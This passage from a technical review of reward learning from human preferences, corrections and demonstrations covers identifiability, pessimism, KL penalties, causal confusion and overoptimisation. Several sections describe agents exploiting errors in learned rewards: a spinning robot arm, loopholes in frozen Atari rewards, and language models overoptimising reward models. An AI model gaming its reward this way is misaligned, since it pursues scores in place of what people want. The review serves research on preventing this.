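| Comparisons | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with Boltzmann-rational answers | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
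| Whole trajectories from the start, with Boltzmann-rational answers | Potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Segments of any length, with answers that are never wrong | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

The result in the first row assumes a known β and allows comparisons that researchers rarely ask for, such as whether one step is better than no steps. The answer would show whether driving for another step has a positive or negative reward, and so reveal the added constant. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segment lengths are restricted to some range.

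People who never make mistakes reveal less because their answers show only the order of the options. An example from Knox and colleagues also works for the shuttle. Its normal route is worth 0 points. A shortcut is equally likely to save time or get the shuttle stuck, and getting stuck is worth −10 points. If saving time is worth 11 points, the shortcut is worth 0.5 points on average, and if saving time is worth 9, the average is −0.5. In both cases, someone who always answers correctly ranks saving time first, the normal route second and getting stuck last.

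A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would prefer the normal route to a successful shortcut about once in 8,100 answers if saving time is worth 9 points, and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Like the driver's rare mistakes, these answers are too infrequent to be useful in practice, and a small share of careless clicks would hide the difference between the two rates. Asking about the gamble itself would be better. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine how large the rewards are relative to one another.

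All these results assume that people compare segments by adding up their rewards. Knox and colleagues question this and propose that people judge each segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

### Why accurate predictions may not produce good behaviour

Researchers often check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data. The policy, however, is trained to produce whatever behaviour the model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the policy can therefore concentrate on behaviour whose reward the model overestimates, even if the errors are small on average.

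Suppose passengers have compared rides A and B thousands of times, and the shuttle has correctly learned that B is better. They have compared B with a third ride, C, only once. C's true reward is 1 point lower than B's, so C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the reward that best fits the data ranks C first, and the shuttle takes it every day. The average regret is 0.27 points, and more comparisons of A and B can't reduce it. The model's accuracy on new comparisons of A and B would not reveal the error.

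*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this can happen even when all the usual assumptions hold. In its setting, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the learned weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), but this measure of error gives little weight to combinations of features that the comparisons rarely tested. The paper constructs a problem with only four actions in which the policy that maximises the learned reward has an average regret of at least 0.1, however large n is.

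They also prove that a pessimistic method succeeds on the same problem. It takes every set of weights reasonably consistent with the answers, scores each policy by its lowest return under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. Ride C would score badly because a single answer is consistent with a very low reward. The method's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. The method resembles the cautious planning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used with written rewards.

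Pessimistic methods need data on fewer options than methods that simply maximise the learned reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that simple maximisation needs enough data on every option, because any neglected option might look best by chance. A pessimistic method needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match, so it can't find the best policy if the data never covered it.

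### How much it helps to stay close to the data

A short calculation shows how closeness to the data limits regret. Let e be the average size of the learned reward's errors on the answers that the original model produces. Consider only policies that give each answer at most M times its original probability. For any of these policies, the average error is at most M × e. The policy with the highest learned reward can therefore be worse than the best one in this group by at most

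2 × M × e

The limit includes M × e twice, once for overestimating the chosen policy and once for underestimating the best one. If e is 0.01 points, the limit is 0.2 points when M is 10 and 20 points when M is 1,000. A 20-point limit is useless if the rewards differ by only a few points. A developer also can't get e from the model's accuracy at predicting preferences, because accuracy measures how often the model picks the right winner, not how large its errors are.

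*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related bound on the regret of a policy that always picks the option with the highest learned reward. The regret is at most 2√(C − 1) times the estimation error, where C is larger when the data are sparser for options that some candidate reward would rank first. Raising C from 2 to 101 makes the bound ten times as large.

The KL penalty in language-model training discourages large departures from the data, and Zhu and colleagues regard it as a practical form of pessimism, but it has no fixed limit M. Suppose the original model gives a strange answer to a prompt 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above all the others. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the strange answer 0.7% of the time if κ is 5, 13% if κ is 2, and 96% if κ is 1. A strong penalty limits the effect of this error, but a larger error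 would overcome it. The penalty would also limit how often the policy gives a rare answer that really was 10 points better.

Staying close to the data would have ruled out the backflip, since an untrained robot doesn't do backflips. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking people about the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent finds something that the reward model overrates, people can then see it and rank it lower. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this approach with a bound that has a separate term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's behaviour. Collecting preferences closer to the policy's behaviour can reduce that term, but the analysis doesn't establish how many answers are enough.

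New answers cost money, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old ones. It retrains the reward model as the policy changes and gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This significantly improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't help with answers that never appeared in the data. Simulations with a known true reward can measure how much damage the remaining errors do.

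### Comparisons and demonstrations

People can use comparisons to teach tasks they can't perform themselves. Few people could control each joint of a one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. But they must be able to see what matters. The standard robot tasks penalise large turning forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because viewers can't see those forces in a video. A passenger watching a clip of the shuttle might likewise miss a jolt that they would feel on board.

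Comparisons can also resolve an ambiguity that demonstrations leave open. The driver's braking on wet roads fitted two different rewards: −10 for a skid and 0 for a clean stop, or +8 for a skid and −2 for a clean stop. If she compares a ride that ended in a skid with one that ended in a clean stop, she should prefer the clean stop under the first reward and the skid under the second. Her answer would show which reward the shuttle should use on ice.

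Demonstrations show the agent good behaviour, whereas comparisons only rank what it has already produced. If every attempt is hopeless, comparisons may give it little information about how to succeed. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, and it learned only because people gave it credit for getting close. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore gave their agent both demonstrations and comparisons. It outperformed an agent trained only by imitation in seven of nine games, and outperformed humans in two.

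## Studies of corrections and mixed feedback

A correction resembles both a demonstration and a comparison, because it shows the agent new behaviour and ranks it above what the agent was about to do.

### Learning from a push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push on a robot as evidence about the weights in the person's reward, not as a disturbance. The robot works out how the push bends its planned path, then shifts its weights towards the features of the corrected path:

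change in weights = step size × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

For a feature that the reward subtracts, such as jerk, the change has the opposite sign.

Suppose the shuttle's weights are 1 for progress and 0.2 for jerk, so it plans ride A (10 units of progress and 6 of jerk). The operator brakes early and turns it into ride B (8 and 2). With a step size of 0.1, the weight on progress changes by 0.1 × (8 − 10) = −0.2, and the weight on jerk by −0.1 × (2 − 6) = 0.4:

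| | Weight on progress | Weight on jerk | Return of ride A | Return of ride B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| After the correction | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The shuttle now ranks ride B first. The rule resembles the maximum-entropy update, but it uses the features of the planned ride instead of an average over all possible rides, so it is quick enough to run while the machine is moving.

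The result depends heavily on the step size. At 0.01, the operator would have to make the same correction seven times before the shuttle changed its choice. At 1, the weight on progress would fall to −1, and the shuttle would stay parked instead of driving.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) report in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that learning from physical interaction improved task performance and people's satisfaction. Neither measure shows whether the robot learned the right reward weights, since a robot can correct its current path using weights that would fail in other situations.

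Updating after every push also ignores the connections between pushes. An operator might brake before a bend and accelerate out of it to produce a smooth ride. If the robot learns from each correction separately, the braking lowers the weight on progress and the acceleration raises it. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the robot therefore interprets a sequence of corrections together.

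### Changing one feature at a time

The operator in the example wanted a smoother ride, but her correction also reduced progress. The update then lowered the weight on progress, as if she had wanted to go more slowly. Researchers call this unintended learning. It's common with robot arms, because a push that moves a cup closer to the table can easily tilt the cup too.

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018), the robot identifies the single feature that the person was trying to change and updates only that feature's weight. A simple rule is to pick the feature that changed most. Jerk changed by 4 and progress by 2, so the shuttle raises the weight on jerk to 0.6 and leaves the weight on progress at 1. Ride B still scores higher than ride A, by 6.8 to 6.4.

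The two updates rank other rides differently. Suppose the operator's true weights are 1 and 0.6, and a new ride has 11 units of progress and 6.5 of jerk. Its true return is 7.1, which makes it better than ride B, and the one-feature update ranks the two correctly. The other update, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, scores the new ride at 4.9 and ride B at 5.2, so the shuttle wrongly chooses ride B.

In their user study, people taught the robot better when each push changed one feature's weight than when it changed every weight, especially when the task required changing several features. The method needs a sensible scale for each feature, though. If the shuttle measured progress in units a third as large, progress would have changed by 6 and jerk by 4, and the rule would have picked the wrong feature. A person who wants to change two features also has to make two corrections.

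### When people intervene, and when they don't

The timing of a correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes an earlier model, MILE, in which people tend to intervene when the behaviour they expect from the robot is worse than the behaviour they want by more than some threshold. If nobody intervenes, the behaviour may be merely tolerable. Wang and Fitzgerald also note that people's interventions don't always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing.

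There are different ways to interpret a stop. Larian and colleagues treat it as a preference for standing still at that point over carrying on. The two options share the same route up to the stop, so the answer depends only on features found along that route. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead assume that people become more likely to stop an agent as its mistakes accumulate:

P(stop now) = 1 − exp(−λ × recent losses)

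Here a loss is the return the agent gives up by not taking the best action. Older losses count less, and λ describes how strict the person is.

Suppose the shuttle brakes hard for two steps. An operator who minds jolts loses 1 point at each step, while one who doesn't mind them loses nothing. Let λ be 0.5, and let a loss count half as much if it comes one step later. The operator who minds jolts would stop the shuttle 39% of the time at the first step and, if she hadn't, 53% of the time at the second, so she would let both steps pass only 29% of the time. If the shuttle initially assigns equal probability to the two kinds of operator, it assigns a 78% probability to the operator not minding jolts after she lets both steps pass.

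This calculation assumes she was watching. If there was a 50% chance she was looking at her phone throughout, the belief should rise only to 61%.

### Corrections the person could not have made

Choice-set misspecification is an error about which options a person has, such as overlooking a driver's speed limiter. Suppose the shuttle is about to take ride A, and the operator's only control is an emergency brake, which would leave the ride with 5 units of progress and 8 of jerk. She lets the shuttle continue. She would almost always do so whether her weights were 1 and 1 or 3 and 1, so her choice is almost no evidence about them.

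Now suppose the shuttle wrongly believes that she could also have braked gently to produce ride B. It then treats her inaction as a choice of ride A over ride B, which is much more likely under weights of 3 and 1 than under 1 and 1. The probability it assigns to weights of 3 and 1 rises from 50% to 88%, and to 98% after another such ride. The shuttle has wrongly learned that an operator who hates jolts likes speed, and more data of the same kind makes it more confident in this error.

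The opposite mistake does less harm here. If she can brake gently but the shuttle's model of her includes only the emergency brake, the shuttle learns almost nothing from her inaction, although it should learn something.

Physical corrections are especially prone to this problem. In the reward-rational choice formula, the options include every displacement of the robot's joints, but a person standing on one side of a robot arm can't produce all of them. One remedy is to assume only that the corrected path is better than the planned path it replaced, since the person could certainly have allowed the planned one. Another is for the robot to estimate whether its model can explain a correction, an approach Wang and Fitzgerald attribute to Bobu and colleagues.

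### Turning corrections into preferences

Wang and Fitzgerald take the first approach and also use what happened before the intervention. Their data come from an earlier study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They used 876 corrections, leaving out those made in the last tenth of the robot's planned movement.

One study turns each correction into pairwise preferences. For the period after the person intervenes, it compares the corrected path with the planned one, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. For the period before, it tries two assumptions: that each moment is worse than the one before until the person steps in, or that the robot's behaviour improves to a peak and then gets worse.

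They then test the learned values on two tasks. Goal inference means working out where the person wanted the object to go, from a fine grid of possible locations. Forecasting means predicting how many seconds remain before the person intervenes. The table shows average errors from the runs used to choose the settings (the goal error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence):

| Source of preferences | Goal error | Forecasting error |
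|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot was most useful for inferring the goal, while the timing of their corrections was most useful for forecasting. A combination of the matched-point and steady-decline methods did well on both tasks, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single method on either. Its results hardly changed for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

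The corrections came from real people, but the tests leave some practical questions open. Training used the true goal of each movement, which might not be available to a robot in use. The forecasting data contained only movements that somebody corrected, so the model learned to predict when an intervention would happen but not whether one would. The steady-decline assumption may fail on the road, where a shuttle can drive well until a cyclist suddenly appears. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot.

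### Combining demonstrations with preferences

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that earlier methods of combining feedback needed either prior information about the tasks people might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both requirements are awkward when someone is pushing a robot and expects it to respond. More recent methods are intended for wider use, but researchers have compared them mainly by using programs as the teachers.

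*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that converts all feedback into rankings. It ranks a good demonstration above everything the agent has done so far, and a demonstration of failure below all of it. It then models each item as chosen from a set containing that item and everything ranked below it. If a demonstration has a return of 3 and two of the agent's attempts have returns of 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the demonstration is e³/(e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 84%. The method does not have to sum over all the trajectories a demonstrator could have produced.

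In four simulated tasks, Brown and colleagues gave each method a mixture of preferences and good demonstrations. LEOPARD earned the most true reward in all four. In Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to run, it averaged 2,630. The usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and preferences second averaged −766 with its best settings. The inverse reinforcement learning method used in its first stage had reached 1,780 on its own with twice as many demonstrations. Brown and colleagues warn that a learner trained in stages may forget what it learned from the demonstrations. However, LEOPARD also had rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use.

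They also varied the mixture while holding the overall amount of feedback roughly constant, so adding one type meant having less of another:

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
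| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Preferences combined with good demonstrations did fairly well in every environment, but no mixture was best in all of them. Preferences alone failed in Cliff Walking, where the score of −252 is about what an agent gets if it loses a point at each of 250 steps and never reaches the goal. Adding bad demonstrations appeared to help in Cliff Walking and to hurt in Half Cheetah and Ant.

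### Four types of feedback

MAVRL combines preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops. A neural network estimates the reward for each state and action, along with its uncertainty. Each type of feedback has its own formula for the probability that the teacher would give it under a candidate reward, and training adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The designer therefore has to describe how reliable each type is, but doesn't have to decide how many comparisons one demonstration is worth.

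Baur and colleagues found that, in a small grid world, each type of feedback left different gaps in the reward estimates. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's route but little information elsewhere. Preferences covered more of the grid but could overrate places that trajectories often passed through. Ratings identified the goal, and stops showed which areas to avoid.

The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments, scoring a random policy as 0 and a nearly optimal one as 100. In their main comparison, the mixture had more feedback in total than any single type. They then repeated the tests with the same total for every combination:

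| Environment | Best single type | All four, more feedback | Best single type, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Sparse grid | 95 | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| Trap grid | 78 | 95 | 75 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 112 |

When the total number of feedback items was the same, using all four types had no clear advantage over using the best single type, and in the trap grid it was much worse. The total in the grids was only 64 items, which is few to divide among four types. A well-chosen pair could still help. Demonstrations and ratings together scored 99 in the cliff grid, compared with 62 for the best single type. Mixing seems to help most when each type provides information that another lacks and there is enough feedback of each type.

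How the feedback types are combined also matters. When the researchers trained a separate reward on each type and averaged the rewards, the score in the cliff grid was 55. Separately learned rewards can differ in scale and shaping, so one may dominate the average.

### Feedback from several environments

A new environment is sometimes more useful than another type of feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if its trajectories never differ in some combination of features that matters in other environments. For example, no amount of feedback from dry roads reveals the penalty for driving through a flood.

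Their teaching program first picks the environments that add the most new constraints on the weights, then picks the most informative feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 grid maps, holding back 10 maps from each. In the simpler family, the learned rewards had zero regret on the held-back maps with every type of feedback. Random teaching with the same number of items left some regret in every case.

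In the other family, which contained lava, random stops were more informative than random comparisons. Stops tended to occur just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A type of feedback that is weak in general can therefore be useful if it is mostly about the outcome that matters most.

The teacher in these tests knew the true reward and the training maps, and made no mistakes. The results therefore show how much an ideal teacher could convey, and an untrained person would probably convey less.

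### When one wrong model spoils the rest

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner is badly wrong about the teacher. For example, their simulated demonstrator acted almost at random, while the learner assumed that it was nearly perfect. The table shows the scores when the learner had all four types of feedback:

| Type with the wrong model | Cliff grid | Sparse grid |
|---|---|---|
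| None | 100 | 100 |
| Preferences | 90 | 90 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 |
| All four | 43 | 50 |

The other types of feedback made up for errors about preferences, ratings or stops, but not for errors about demonstrations. The learner had scored 92 in the cliff grid and 82 in the sparse grid with only preferences and ratings, so it would probably have done better without the demonstrations.

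A likely reason is the weight the learner gives each demonstrated action. Suppose one candidate reward makes an action 0.5 points better than the alternative, and another makes it 0.5 points worse. With an assumed β of 10, seeing the action once favours the first reward by 148 to 1. With the demonstrator's actual β of 0.1, it should favour that reward by only 1.05 to 1. If a passenger's answer has a probability of 88% under one reward and 12% under another, it favours the first by about 7 to 1. It would take three such answers to outweigh a single random action, and a demonstration contains many actions.

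Adding other types of feedback therefore protects against a wrong model of one type only if that model doesn't lead the learner to give that type so much weight that it overwhelms the rest. Baur and colleagues suggest that the learner could estimate each type's reliability along with the reward, instead of assuming it. That would address a wrong β, but not a model that overlooks a habit such as braking late or is mistaken about which options a person had. They leave tests with real human feedback to future work.

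## Simulation tests in which the true reward is known

Most simulation tests of reward learning follow the same steps:

1. The experimenter chooses a true reward and hides it from the learner, and a program uses it to answer comparisons.
2. A reward model learns from the answers.
3. An agent trains on the learned reward.
4. The experimenter scores the agent's behaviour with the true reward.

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on human feedback might score badly. The reward model may not fit the feedback, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, people may answer wrongly, or they may want something other than what the researchers score. If a program answers in people's place, according to the true reward, only the first two reasons remain. To tell which applies, researchers take a policy they know is good and compute its return under the learned reward. If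 that return is lower than the return of the agent's own policy, the reward model is wrong.

These tests leave out people's habits and mistakes unless the experimenter programs them in. The true reward is also usually a short formula, which may be easier to learn than what a passenger wants. A failure is more informative than a success because the learner had cleaner feedback than people are likely to give.

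### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on something that merely accompanies what people care about. Suppose the shuttle should halt at a stop 100 metres away, and loses a point for each metre by which it misses. In every recorded ride it halted at the stop or short of it. A reward that simply increases with distance travelled fits these rides perfectly:

| Shuttle halts at | True reward | Learned reward |
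|---|---|---|
| 90 m | −10 | −10 |
| 99 m | −1 | −1 |
| 150 m | −50 | 50 |

An agent trained on the learned reward would drive past the stop and keep going.

Tien, He and colleagues found the same mistake in a simulated robot that feeds a patient (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). In most of the training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

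They also tested a robot arm that reaches for a target and one that scratches an itch. For each task they took a well-trained policy, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and compared every pair of the 324 resulting trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
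|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranked the poor policy trained on it above the good policy. For example, the reaching arm folded up and spun very fast, which earned a learned return of 45, compared with 3 for a policy that reached the target. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the arm spun far faster than in any of those data.

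Some of the reward models that Tien and colleagues trained were more than 99% accurate on new comparisons and still produced poor policies. This result is consistent with the proof by Zhu and colleagues.

### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds as inputs. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these irrelevant inputs they removed. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

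Leaving out a relevant input also hurt performance. When the reward model couldn't observe what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

One simulated user followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and gave the wrong answer in less than 3% of comparisons. The reward model trained on its answers was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on perfect answers, but it produced a far worse policy.

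More data helped in some tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in scratching. The scratching robot has to touch the right spot, move far enough between touches and limit its force, and the reward model never learned this combination. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

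Not every poor result was caused by a bad learned reward. With the largest dataset in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the agent did badly because it failed to maximise a reasonable reward. The learned reward correctly ranked the good policy above the agent's own.

### Better comparisons and reasons

If the data contain a misleading correlation, a learner needs comparisons in which it doesn't hold. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested a way of choosing such comparisons in six small grid tasks. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever it moves. Trajectories that go straight to the goal end with still water, so a learner may learn to reward still water, which the agent can achieve by stopping anywhere.

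Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the new trajectory whose position in the list would reveal the most about the reward, then collects comparisons until that position is clear. Placing a trajectory in a list of 64 takes about six comparisons if each one halves the remaining range, and the position then implies how it compares with all 64. A wrong answer can misplace the trajectory and make other implied comparisons wrong too, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to noisy answers.

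With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava, and from 3.5 to 7.2 in one where the goal was usually in the same place during training. The gains were small in a task that involved fetching keys, and every method did poorly in one that involved finding a door. Each average covers only five runs and depends mostly on how many of them learned the wrong goal. The researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

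Another way to break a correlation is to ask why someone preferred a trajectory. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs each comparison with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and a second network turns each trajectory into a vector. The method, ReCouPLe, splits each trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part perpendicular to it. It learns to predict the preference from the first part. A stricter version also trains the second part to give both trajectories the same score.

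They tested it on a robot that must handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward still ranked the right trajectory first, using the stricter version:

| Training tasks and inputs | Task tested | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, measured positions | Pick up | 60% | 82% |
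| Two tasks, measured positions | Place | 82% | 94% |
| Four tasks, measured positions | Pick up | 71% | 77% |
| Four tasks, measured positions | Pull | 91% | 86% |
| Four tasks, camera images | Pick up | 53% | 96% |

The gains were largest with images, where colour stands out most. Agents trained on these rewards after the colour swap also succeeded more often. In the cube-picking task, accuracy stayed at 78% even when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

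A program generated the reasons, so these results don't show what reasons people would write. Every comparison in the main cube tests also had the same reason, so the reason alone couldn't teach the network which visual feature "larger" refers to. The network could learn this from the training tasks, because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. If it had always been red, the network could have linked "larger" to the colour.

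### Rewards that cannot train a second agent

When a reward and a policy are trained together, the policy may do well even if the final reward is poor in places, because earlier versions of the reward guided it past those places. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, test for this by freezing the final reward and using it to train a new agent from scratch. If the new agent does badly under the true reward, they call the result a relearning failure.

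The researchers first used HalfCheetah, with simulated answers. More practice between rounds of comparisons improved the original agent but worsened the new agents trained on the learned reward. When the original agent practised for 8 million steps in total, nearly all the comparisons were between good attempts, whereas with 1 million steps they covered bad attempts too. The researchers suggest that a reward learned mainly from good attempts guides an untrained agent poorly. They had ten learned rewards for each amount of practice and trained five new agents on each, so the pattern doesn't come from a single unlucky run. However, it didn't appear in their small grid worlds.

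Relearning failures matter whenever someone wants to reuse a reward. If a shuttle company replaced its driving software, switched to a better training algorithm or shared the reward with another company, the old shuttle's good driving would not show that the reward was safe to reuse. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this weakness learns a policy from preferences and uses the reward only as an aid. That may be acceptable if the company plans to keep the policy and discard the reward.

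Ibarz and colleagues had seen the problem in their 2018 Atari experiments. They froze the learned reward from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained while the reward was still being learned. It found loopholes in the frozen reward, so the learned reward climbed while the game score collapsed. The frozen reward did not produce a significantly better agent in any game, although it should have made learning easier.

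An ensemble can remove some of these loopholes. McKinney and colleagues built a two-room grid in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data from which to estimate the reward there. With a single neural network, some new agents did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

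Averaging works here because the networks make different errors. If their errors for a state in the outer room are +3, −1, 0, +1 and −1 points, the average error is only +0.4. Averaging wouldn't help the shuttle that drives past its stop, because all five networks would be trained on the same misleading rides and could make the same mistake.

### How far to optimise a language model

Training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and then does harm, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard that defines the true score. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

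They improved the answers in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the learned reward scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured how far either method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. These curves fitted the true score, measured relative to the starting model:

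best-of-n: true score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| n | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 0.38 |

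Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model. It took much more divergence to make the answers better or worse with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

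Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training them on more data also raised the true score. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger chatbot gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a learned score 2 points above average then have true scores that average only 1 point above average. The learned score overstates the gain, but answers with higher learned scores still have higher true scores on average. For the true score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern among the highest-scoring answers. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model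 keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

Direct preference optimisation and related methods have the same problem, although they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score.

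### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed.

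The logarithm arises because comparisons provide information only about the answers in them, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If true scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. That is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Developers should therefore let K grow in proportion to log M. With a smaller K they give up possible gains, and with a larger one they risk overoptimisation.

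In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters defined the true score, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each learned reward, the researchers found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest true score, up to n = 8,192. With the smallest model and noise-free answers, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, √M 80% and M 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to show which fitted better. With the larger models, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the answers, although the fit was slightly worse.

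Reaching each peak requires stopping at exactly the right point, which developers can't identify without the true score. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

### Remedies for overoptimisation

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing KL divergence from the starting model worked like stopping training early. For a given divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer can guess when to stop.

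Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robots. They trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reward model's training data, and reduced the reward by the classifier's estimate of the difference between the two. This didn't help at any of the four strengths they tested, and the agent appeared to exploit errors in the classifier as well. For direct preference methods, the 2024 study found that a correction for answer length didn't reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

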